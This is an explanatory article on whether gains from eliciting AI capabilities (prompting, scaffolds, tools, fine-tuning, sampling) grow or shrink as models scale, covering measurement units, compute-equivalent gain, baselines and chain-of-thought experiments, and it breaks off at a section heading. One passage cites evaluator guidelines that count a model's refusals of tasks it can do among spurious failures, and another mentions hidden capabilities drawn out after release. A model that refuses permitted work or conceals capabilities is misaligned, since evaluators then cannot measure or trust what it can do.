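# Do the gains from elicitation grow or shrink as AI models get stronger?

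## Elicitation, scaffolds and the two opposing claims

Elicitation means bringing out what a trained AI model can do. It covers anything people do to raise the model's measured performance without repeating its main training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seldom performs at its best when a user types a question and takes the first reply. It may do better with clearer instructions, a web browser, more time to reason or several attempts. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, warns that evaluators who elicit poorly may seriously misjudge a model. The network adds that evaluators need not always aim for maximum performance. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use should elicit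 it to that level.

The elicitation gain is the model's performance with a technique minus its performance without it, on the same tasks. If a model solves 40 problems out of 100 unaided and 55 with a calculator, the calculator's gain is 15 percentage points. Analysts also state gains in other units, such as the extra training computation needed for the same improvement, and the choice of unit can change the conclusion. Elicited capability is the level the model reaches with the technique, here 55%. This figure means little unless the evaluator also states the techniques and budget used. People who build and test AI systems disagree about whether the gain grows or shrinks as models get stronger.

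### From pretrained model to agent

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which continues whatever text a person gives it.

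In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. He said the model might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a web page. The model may well be able to give a good reply. A practised user can draw out that ability by writing the opening lines of a children's book about astronauts, so that the most likely continuation is an explanation for children.

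Post-training makes that trick unnecessary. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People wrote examples of good replies and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 towards replies that the reward model scored highly. InstructGPT answered the Moon request by saying that people went there, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see. The adjustment used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, so OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

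On that reading, developers already do a lot of elicitation through post-training before they release a model. Outside evaluators usually take this as given and count only what is added afterwards. But post-training now includes some of what users used to add themselves. Users of earlier models had to ask in the prompt for intermediate steps (a chain of thought), whereas developers now use post-training to make reasoning models, which write out those steps before they answer.

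Suppose the explanation must also go on a web page, its dates must match a reliable source, and every word must appear on a school's reading list. A post-trained model can write a plausible text in one go, but it needs other software, called a scaffold, to look up a date or run a check. Many sources call this software a "harness". AISafety.info, an introductory site, notes that the term does not usually cover code that alters the model's internals.

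The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a line in an agreed format, such as a command to search for the date of the landing. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then drafts the page and writes a short program that compares each word with the reading list. The scaffold runs the program and returns the words that fail. This loop continues until the model submits the page or uses up its budget. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, built agents of this kind for a study of GPT-4 (METR, 2024). The simplest had little more than this loop, a short opening prompt, and tools for running system commands and Python code.

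*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model and a harness, and divides the harness into six parts. In the Moon example, an observation interface turns web pages into text the model can process, and a context manager selects how much of that text goes into the next call. The control loop determines whether the model is called again. An action interface executes the commands, a store keeps the drafts, and a verification layer tests the result and blocks forbidden actions. Changing any of these parts can change the score even when the model stays the same.

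### The main techniques

Prompting changes the model's input text, for instance by asking it to plan first or showing it a few solved examples. Tools let the model pass part of the work to other software, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. Scaffolds organise many calls to the model into one process, and some have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. In repeated sampling and selection, the model produces several candidates, and a vote, a test or another model picks one. METR's most elaborate agent generated eight candidate actions at every step and took the one a reward model rated highest. Light fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of examples, such as records of successful tool use.

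This grouping follows, with small changes, the one in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI. The paper also distinguishes one-time costs, such as fine-tuning a model to use a tool, from costs that recur with every use, such as generating many candidate answers. Evaluators therefore set an inference budget, which is a limit on the tokens (word fragments), attempts or money that can be spent on a task. Without such a limit, one model may outscore another because it had a larger budget.

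Models sometimes fail at tasks they are capable of doing. Guidelines for evaluators that METR (2024) published alongside its GPT-4 study sort failures by how readily elicitation fixes them. Some are spurious: a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. A little fine-tuning or a better scaffold fixes these on practically any task. METR calls other failures real because they have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A third group involves trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one kind of task hurts on another. For example, a model that checks every step carefully may run out of budget before it finishes. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures really cluster this way. Still, the scheme explains why it is hard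 to work out by reasoning alone whether gains from elicitation will grow or shrink. A stronger model may make fewer spurious errors, leaving less for elicitation to fix, but it may also get far enough into hard tasks for good tools to begin to help.

### Why gains might shrink, and why they might grow

The case for shrinking gains starts from how engineers build scaffolds. When they see a model fail at something, they add a component that does it for the model. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues that a scaffold therefore contains assumptions about what the model cannot do on its own, and that these become outdated as the model improves. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process at once, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared this text and let the agent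 start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early, which made the resets unnecessary. Their earlier benefit was a compensating gain, one that comes from doing for the model what it cannot yet do reliably.

Developers speed this up when they train a successful outside technique into the next model, because adding it from outside then changes little. Guo and colleagues call this process internalization (it is also called absorption) and see it in planning, tool use, verification and error recovery. A high starting score also limits the gain, since a model that already solves 95 out of 100 tasks can solve at most five more.

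Those who expect growing gains point out that a model benefits from an aid only if it can use it. A command line does nothing for a model that cannot write a valid command, and a second attempt is of little use to a model that cannot tell which of its two answers is better. Gains of this sort are amplifying, meaning they appear only above some level of ability. In another example from Anthropic's post, its engineers gave successive Claude models the same tool, a folder for notes, to use while playing a Pokémon game. Claude Sonnet 3.5 filled it with what the characters in the game said, including near-duplicate entries, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept tactical notes and a file of lessons from its own failures. On this view, engineers can add more useful scaffolding as models improve, and there will always be tasks just beyond what a model can do unaided.

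An Anthropic engineering post on agents that build whole software applications supports both claims. The scaffold included an evaluator, a separate agent that tried out the finished application and reported bugs. With Claude Opus 4.5, the test projects were at the limit of what the model could build alone, and the evaluator caught serious faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could build more alone, so the evaluator became unnecessary on projects well within the model's ability, but it still helped on projects at the limit. This is one engineer's experience with a small number of builds, but the reasoning is general. For a given task, the gain from an aid may be near zero while the model is too weak to use it, rise as the model becomes able to, and fall again once the model succeeds unaided. Someone who sees only part of this pattern could therefore conclude either that gains grow with ability or that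 they shrink.

### Why the answer matters before training

Developers often have to decide what security a model will need before it exists, and evaluators often have to decide whether today's tests leave enough room for future models. Both decisions depend on how well the model will perform once people have worked to improve its results. According to METR's guidelines, this later work matters because thieves or employees may fine-tune a model, and a widely used model will have users who try many approaches. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a capability evaluation as meant to give an upper bound on the scores of particular models.

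Forecasters who measure an add-on's gain today and assume it will stay the same can err in either direction. Suppose a scaffold adds 20 percentage points to the current model's score, and forecasters expect the next model to solve 60% of the same tasks unaided. Adding the same 20 points gives a forecast of 80%. If the gain shrinks to 2 points, the true figure is 62%, and the developer may have held back a harmless model or paid for safeguards it did not need. If the gain grows to 30 points, the true figure is 90%, and any safety margin based on the 20-point gain is too small. Companies that sell agents face the same uncertainty when they decide how much engineering to put into a scaffold that the next model may make redundant.

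The British government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, suggests that the best performance people can elicit from a current model may be an easy proxy for the capabilities of future models. This is reasonable if developers build current elicitation techniques into later models. However, the proxy only predicts the next model's unaided score, and doesn't show how much further new elicitation would raise it.

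### One fixed technique or the best available technique

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is how the gain from a fixed technique, such as a scaffold with the same prompts and tools, varies between models. The second is how the gain varies when each model gets the best available technique for it.

Write P(m, e) for the performance of model m with technique e, and P(m, 0) for its performance with none. The gain from a fixed technique is

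G(m, e) = P(m, e) − P(m, 0).

The gain from the best available technique is the largest value of G(m, e) over all the techniques that people have found for m and can run within a stated budget. It is always at least as large as the gain from any single technique in that set, but the two can move in opposite directions as models get stronger. The following example uses invented figures.

| | Older model | Newer model |
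|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 30% | 60% |
| With scaffold A | 50% | 62% |
| With scaffold B | 32% | 80% |
| Gain from A | 20 points | 2 points |
| Gain from B | 2 points | 20 points |
| Gain from the better scaffold | 20 points | 20 points |

A researcher who tests only scaffold A on these two models will report that gains fall sharply, and one who tests only B will report that they rise sharply. If each model is tested with the scaffold that works better for it, the gain is the same for both. The Anthropic engineer who built the coding agents expects something similar, arguing that the space of interesting scaffolds "moves" as models improve rather than shrinking. Findings that old scaffolds have stopped helping are compatible with that view. Refuting it would require searching for new scaffolds for the new model and finding little.

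The best available technique is the harder of the two to measure, because it depends on how thoroughly people have searched. METR concedes that it put most of its effort into GPT-4 agents and largely reused the same techniques on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which might have done better with equal attention. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden capabilities out of a model long after its release, so the best available gain can rise even when the model hasn't changed. Stronger models can also increase the gain for weaker ones by writing scaffolds for them. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies such scaffolds and notes that researchers still lack a systematic account of why scaffolds help, or how much of the improvement comes from shortcuts that work only on one benchmark. A long search for the highest score makes such shortcuts more likely, so the International Network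 tells evaluators to tune their techniques on one set of tasks and report results on another that they have not looked at.

Which of the two gains a forecaster needs depends on the decision. A company that wants to know whether its present scaffold will still be worth its cost with the next model needs the fixed-technique gain. Risk assessors need the best available gain, since thieves and determined users will also try newer scaffolds. Comparing models under identical prompts does not fully measure either gain if the prompts were tuned on one of the models. The International Network says the choice between keeping prompts constant and seeking each model's best performance should depend on the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one.

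## How the choice of measure can make the same gain grow or shrink

Researchers can get identical scores from a scaffold and still disagree about whether its gain grows as models get stronger. They may measure the gain as a difference or a ratio, compare against different baselines, or rank the models' ability differently.

### One technique in four units

An imaginary technique might always add 1 to the log-odds of success. The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The log-odds are 0 for a model that succeeds half the time, about −4 for one that succeeds 1.8% of the time and about 3 for one that succeeds 95.3% of the time. Adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the model's starting success rate.

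Here p is the success rate without the technique and q is the rate with it. The table shows four common measures of the gain for a weak, a middling and a strong model, calculated from unrounded rates.

| Measure | Formula | Weak: 1.8% to 4.7% | Middling: 37.8% to 62.2% | Strong: 95.3% to 98.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | q − p | 2.9 | 24.5 | 2.9 |
| Ratio of success rates | q / p | 2.6 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
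| Share of failures removed | (q − p) / (1 − p) | 3% | 39% | 62% |
| Log-odds | ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p)) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As models get stronger, the gain rises and then falls in percentage points, falls as a ratio, rises as a share of failures removed, and stays constant in log-odds. All four descriptions are correct, and which one is useful depends on the decision being made.

Percentage points are useful to a company with 1,000 tasks to complete, because they show how many more tasks will get done. With the technique, the weak model completes about 29 more, the middling one 245 more and the strong one 29 more. The ratio of success rates matters to someone who can keep trying until they succeed once, such as an attacker. If attempts are independent, the technique cuts the average number of attempts needed from 56 to 21 for the weak model, but barely changes it for the strong one.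 The share of failures removed matters when a person must find and repair every mistake. With the strong model, failures per 1,000 tasks drop from 47 to 18, which more than halves the repair work.

Log-odds are useful for comparing models far apart in ability, because they stretch the small differences near 0% and 100%. Whether they are the right scale depends on how ability translates into scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one such relation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

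score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope particular to the benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a success rate. Under this equation, a technique that adds a fixed amount to capability also adds a fixed amount to the log-odds on any one benchmark. But when the researchers replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line predicted scores about as well. Under the straight line, the same technique would add a fixed number of percentage points, except near the two ends. A gain of 10 points adds 1.2 to the log-odds when it takes a model from 5% to 15%, 0.4 from 45% to 55%, and 1.2 from 85% to 95%. Reporting a trend in log-odds is therefore a modelling choice.

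Log-odds have practical problems too. On a test of 100 tasks, one extra success adds 0.7 to the log-odds if the model had solved one task before, but only 0.04 if it had solved 50, so luck matters much more at the extremes. A score of zero has no finite log-odds. The log-odds of an average score can also understate the gain on each task. Suppose a model succeeds 4.7% of the time on half the tasks and 95.3% of the time on the rest. A technique that adds 1 to the log-odds of every task raises the average from 50% to 55%, which adds only 0.2 to the log-odds of the average. These cautions also apply to the section on coding agents, which converts real coding scores to log-odds.

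### Compute-equivalent gain

Another approach is to ask how much more training would have produced the same improvement. The survey of elicitation techniques that Tom Davidson and three co-authors published with Epoch AI in 2023 calls this the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. "Compute" is short for the number of calculations used in training. The definition has four steps:

1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
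2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A CEG of 5 means that the technique helps as much as using five times the training compute. The definition assumes that developers always use compute as efficiently as possible. Since the authors ran no experiments, they usually searched published results for a smaller model that used the technique and beat a larger one that did not. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the CEG.

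On two sets of maths problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) more than scaling it up to 540 billion did. Both sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much compute to train, and the survey lists a CEG above 9 for chain of thought. The survey also covers LATS, an agent scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions. On the coding test HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with only a few solved examples in its prompt. The survey's guess is that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, which gives a CEG above 10. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per task, which the CEG doesn't include.

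These figures are for models from 2022 and 2023, and the survey gives reasons to distrust the figures. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and the technique look more useful. Repeating the chain-of-thought estimate with another family of models gave values between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The survey calculates each CEG at a single scale and says it is unclear how the CEG changes with training compute. It therefore shows that elicitation could produce large gains, but not whether those gains were growing.

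### Constant, growing and shrinking CEGs

Suppose a researcher plots performance against training compute, with each step to the right representing ten times as much compute. If a technique has a CEG of 10 at every scale, its curve is the baseline curve moved one step to the left. An Epoch AI newsletter uses this picture for improvements in training software, and contrasts this parallel shift with a change in slope, where the gain grows or shrinks as compute increases.

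The next table uses invented figures for three techniques. In this example, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the unaided model's log-odds. Each technique's cells give its CEG, then its gain in percentage points.

| Training compute | Unaided score | Constant CEG | Growing CEG | Shrinking CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 10; 7.2 points | 1; 0 points | 32; 13.5 points |
| 10 | 11.9% | 10; 15.0 points | 3.2; 6.3 points | 10; 15.0 points |
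| 100 | 26.9% | 10; 23.1 points | 10; 23.1 points | 3.2; 10.9 points |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 10; 23.1 points | 32; 31.8 points | 1; 0 points |

With a constant CEG, the gain in percentage points still triples before it levels off. The technique with a shrinking CEG also adds more points on the second model than on the first, even though its CEG falls by two-thirds. A researcher who had only those two models and measured in points would conclude that the technique's gain was growing.

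When the CEG varies with scale, the four-step definition gives a different answer from another reasonable definition, the amount of compute the technique saves at a fixed level of performance. At a training compute of 100, a model using the technique with the growing CEG matches an unaided model with ten times the compute. But the technique needs a compute of about 22 to match the unaided score of 26.9% at a compute of 100, which is only a 4.6-fold saving. The Epoch AI survey warns readers to check which definition a figure uses before comparing it with another.

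A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also depends on how much training compute helps. If the log-odds rise by k for every tenfold increase in compute, a technique that adds δ to the log-odds has a CEG of 10^(δ/k). With δ = 1, the CEG is 10 when k is 1 and 100 when k is 0.5. The technique adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases, so a CEG can rise just because extra training compute has become less useful.

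CEG loses its meaning when more training does not improve the unaided model's score. One of the eight tests in the repeated chain-of-thought estimate was Aqua, a mathematical test on which the larger unaided model did worse than the smaller one. Chain of thought helped more on Aqua than on any of the other tests, yet the formula gave a CEG of 0.05, which would normally mean that the technique was harmful. In another case, a fitted line gave a CEG of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority voting on a maths benchmark. The paper describes some of these fitted values as implausibly high. It gives no CEG for many agent scaffolds, because no amount of extra training would let a bare language model browse the web.

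Research on pretraining gives some evidence that a single multiplier can be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the CEG as a function of compute. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Most of the other changes they tested gave about the same advantage at every scale. An earlier statistical analysis of historical models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that scale had a negligible effect on such improvements.

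*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sketches an extreme alternative to the constant multiplier, in which better algorithms help only once developers have enough compute to use them, much like an amplifying gain. It treats the constant multiplier as conclusively refuted, which seems too strong. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that the LSTM result comes from very small models and that the researchers extended it across about five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also leave scaffolding out of their study and say only that it might depend on scale. Their work is a good reason to measure an elicitation technique at several scales, but it does not show whether the gain will grow or shrink.

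### The baseline

An elicitation gain is a difference, so its size depends on the starting point. In the invented example below, each generation has a pretrained model, the post-trained version that the developer releases, and the released version with a scaffold.

| | Older generation | Newer generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10% | 20% |
| Post-trained model | 30% | 70% |
| Post-trained model with scaffold | 50% | 80% |
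| Gain over the pretrained model | 40 points | 60 points |
| Gain over the post-trained model | 20 points | 10 points |

The gain grows when measured from the pretrained model but halves when measured from the released model. The two gains also move in opposite directions in log-odds, where the first rises from 2.2 to 2.8 and the second falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Absorption would produce this pattern, because it moves a technique's benefit from the scaffold to post-training. The gain over the released model is the relevant one for what outsiders can add to that model, and the gain over the pretrained model is the relevant one for how far a stolen pretrained model could be improved. The choice of baseline also matters for METR's comparison with pretrained GPT-4, which a later section describes.

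The Epoch AI survey mixes these starting points. It counts the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT as an enhancement and estimates a CEG above 3,900 for following instructions, though the training brought no gain on many other language tests. The survey also gives a CEG above 22 for having a model write its own programming exercises and train on the correct solutions. That figure is relative to a model with no fine-tuning for coding, and the authors expected less improvement over a stronger baseline.

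Reasoning models blur the boundary further. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates a CEG of about 9 for OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on a set of difficult science questions. This estimate includes both the extra training that made o1 a reasoning model and its longer thinking on each question. The analysts could estimate the two parts separately for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each contributed about half. An evaluator whose baseline is the reasoning model with little thinking would count only the gain from longer thinking as elicitation. The analysts also had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. For example, they compared o3 with GPT-4o but acknowledged that OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

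A fixed baseline can also mislead if it is old enough. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token, trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Similarly, a forecaster who measures every new scaffold against a single short prompt from 2022 may report steady progress long after new scaffolds have stopped improving on one another.

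### The order of the models

To say that gains grow "as models get stronger", researchers have to rank the models. They rank them by number of parameters, training compute, release date or some measure of ability. These rankings often agree within one family of models, especially when the developer trained every size on the same text, but they can disagree badly between families.

Whether a gain grows or shrinks as models get stronger can depend on how strength is measured, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show. A 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's page *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet Ho and colleagues rate GPT-5 well above GPT-4.5 in capability. Suppose a scaffold added 12 points to GPT-4.5's score and 5 to GPT-5's (these numbers are invented). The gain would shrink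 if the models were ranked by release date or capability, but grow if they were ranked by training compute.

Each ranking suits a different forecast. Training compute suits a forecaster who knows how large a planned training run will be. Release date suits a company wondering whether its scaffold will still be useful in a year, but this ranking also reflects many changes at once, including absorption and better training data. Ability comes closest to the usual question. But if the researcher measures ability with the same unaided scores used to calculate the gain, a model that happens to do badly on the unaided run will look both weak and much improved, so chance alone can make gains appear to shrink with ability. Measuring ability with a separate benchmark or a second unaided run avoids this.

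An index built from many benchmarks also helps, although its scores may already reflect some elicitation. Ho and colleagues took many of their scores from outside sources that did not use the same scaffold for every model, and when a model had several scores, they kept the highest.

### Floors, ceilings and pass marks

A benchmark can only show differences between models whose abilities fall within its range. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. An elicitation technique will therefore seem to do almost nothing if the benchmark is far too hard or too easy for the model.

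The ends are not always at 0% and 100%. Random guessing earns 25% on questions with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Suppose a technique doubles the share of four-option questions a model can really answer, from 4% to 8%, and the model guesses the rest. Its score rises from 28% to 31%, so the ratio is 1.1 instead of 2. Now suppose one task in ten is faulty and always counts as a failure. A technique that raises success on the sound tasks from 90% to 98% raises the reported score from 81% to 88.2%. The log-odds gain is 1.7 on the sound tasks and only 0.6 in the reported scores. With a known floor f and ceiling c, an analyst can correct a score s before calculating any gain:

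corrected score = (s − f) / (c − f).

A harder benchmark restores the room for improvement but makes the old and new gains hard to compare. In Ho and colleagues' equation, the same increase in capability gives twice the log-odds gain on a benchmark with twice the slope. Ideally, researchers would also test the older models on the new benchmark.

Pass marks can also change the apparent size of a gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a case where a model's underlying score rises smoothly with scale but the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a threshold, so the reported ability jumps from 0 to 1. Long tasks can have a similar effect, because one failed step can cause the whole task to fail. If a task requires success on ten independent steps, a technique that adds 5 percentage points to the success rate of each step adds far more points to the whole-task success rate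 of a stronger model. A model that rises from 60% to 65% per step improves from 0.6% to 1.3% on the whole task, while one that rises from 90% to 95% per step improves from 35% to 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), argued that such metrics explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models. But changing the metric doesn't always make the improvement look gradual. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the claim on two multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing right-or-wrong scoring with two continuous measures based on the probabilities the model gave to the answers. Performance still began to improve only once the model's pretraining loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain point. A threshold that appears under several metrics is better evidence of a real change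 in ability than one that appears only under pass-or-fail scoring.

### A checklist for claimed trends

- Recalculate the gain from the raw scores in at least one other unit, and choose the unit that fits the decision.
- Find out whether the baseline is a pretrained model, a released model or a model that already had some help.
- Check what ranks the models from weak to strong, and whether another ranking would reverse the trend.
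- Look for scores near the guessing floor or the ceiling, and count how many tasks the difference amounts to.
- For a CEG, check that more training compute raises the unaided score on that benchmark.
- Count the models. Two can't reveal a gain that rises and then falls.

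## Experiments across model sizes: techniques that help only large models

Researchers can test whether a technique's gain grows with model size by applying it to several models from the same family. These models share a design and most of their training data, so they differ mainly in parameter count and training compute. Experiments of this kind from 2022 produced the best-known evidence that gains grow with size.

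### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two prompts on sets of maths word problems. Both usually began with the same eight solved examples. The standard prompt gave only the answer to each example, while the chain-of-thought prompt also showed the working. The model then had to solve a new problem in the same style, without further training.

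The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that take several steps to solve. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. The researchers had to infer the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
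| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

The paper concluded that chain of thought helps only at around 100 billion parameters. That figure is rough, since PaLM already gained 20 points at 62 billion and had no model between 8 and 62 billion to test. Between the two larger PaLM models, the gain grows in points and also in log-odds, from 1.4 to 1.8.

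The gain seems to come from the written reasoning itself. When LaMDA's largest model printed a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no words, it did about as well as with the standard prompt. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Small models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense, and they often repeated themselves or never reached a readable answer. One problem asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. PaLM with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion version converted the feet to inches first and got 8.

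In the same experiments, another gain was smaller for stronger models. The researchers took the equations in each model's reasoning and recalculated them with a Python program. On MAWPS, a set of mostly easier problems, this calculator raised the score of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 19.1% to 42.7%. LaMDA's largest model rose from 57.9% to 69.3%, but PaLM's largest rose only from 93.3% to 93.5%. These models come from different families, so this comparison is less controlled than the one above. Still, the pattern fits a compensating gain, because the calculator corrects arithmetic errors and the strongest model makes few of them.

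### Other techniques with a threshold

Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called a technique emergent if it helped large enough models but had no effect on smaller ones or made them worse. The table shows some of their examples, with the training compute of the smallest model that benefited from each. Compute is in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

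| Technique | Training compute | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to write out the working in 8-digit addition | 8.9 × 10^19 | LaMDA, 40 million |
| Supplying reference text for fact checking | 1.3 × 10^22 | Gopher, 7.1 billion |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 1.3 × 10^23 | FLAN, 68 billion |
| Chain of thought on maths word problems | 1.3 × 10^23 | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| Majority vote over several chains of thought | 1.3 × 10^23 | LaMDA, 68 billion |
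| Asking the model whether its own answer is true | 2.6 × 10^23 | Anthropic model, 52 billion |
| Chain of thought without solved examples | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Adding explanations to solved examples | 5.0 × 10^23 | Gopher, 280 billion |

The highest threshold here is more than 5,000 times the lowest, so there is no single size at which models start to benefit from elicitation. We can't tell from this list how often gains grow with model size, because the survey included only techniques that start to work at some scale. It would leave out a technique that helps every model equally, or one that helps only small models.

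### Why small improvements in each step matter

Suppose a problem takes eight steps, any mistake makes the answer wrong, and the model has the same chance of getting each step right. The chance of a correct solution is then the accuracy per step raised to the eighth power. Suppose also that the model is right 25% of the time when it answers directly.

| Accuracy per step | All eight steps correct | Gain over a direct answer |
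|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | −8 points |
| 95% | 66% | +41 points |
| 99% | 92% | +67 points |

Writing out the steps hurts the weakest model and helps the other two. The two methods perform equally well at about 84% accuracy per step. A prompt can therefore go from harmful to very useful without any sudden change in the model's ability.

The table holds the score for direct answers at 25%, which favours the view that gains grow. If the best model scored 85% when answering directly, its gain would be only 7 points. Wei and colleagues likewise expected chain of thought to help most on hard, multi-step problems where larger models improve little with the standard prompt. On problems that needed only one operation, PaLM's largest model scored 94.1% with or without chain of thought.

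Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same reasoning to much longer tasks. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s is approximately

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A technique that halves the errors at each step would roughly double the length of task that the 99% and 99.9% models can complete at that success rate. That adds about 69 steps for the 99% model and about 693 for the 99.9% model, so the more accurate model gains ten times as many steps from the same proportional improvement.

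The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. To see how models actually behave, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

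All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total correct for much longer. Even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% on each turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy fell partly because the conversation got longer and partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The researchers showed the effect of earlier mistakes by planting wrong totals in the conversation. Larger models lost less accuracy as the conversation grew, but the planted errors still affected them.

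Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. For the other models, a simple scaffold that deletes the earlier turns reduced the problem. This scaffold can help much less when a model is already unaffected by its mistakes.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, could add over 100. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

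These results support the idea that improvements in accuracy per step compound, but the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their scoring also gives no credit for correcting an error, which an agent with a good test suite can often do. The simple formula may therefore exaggerate how much a practical agent gains from higher accuracy per step.

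### Fine-tuning on 29 examples

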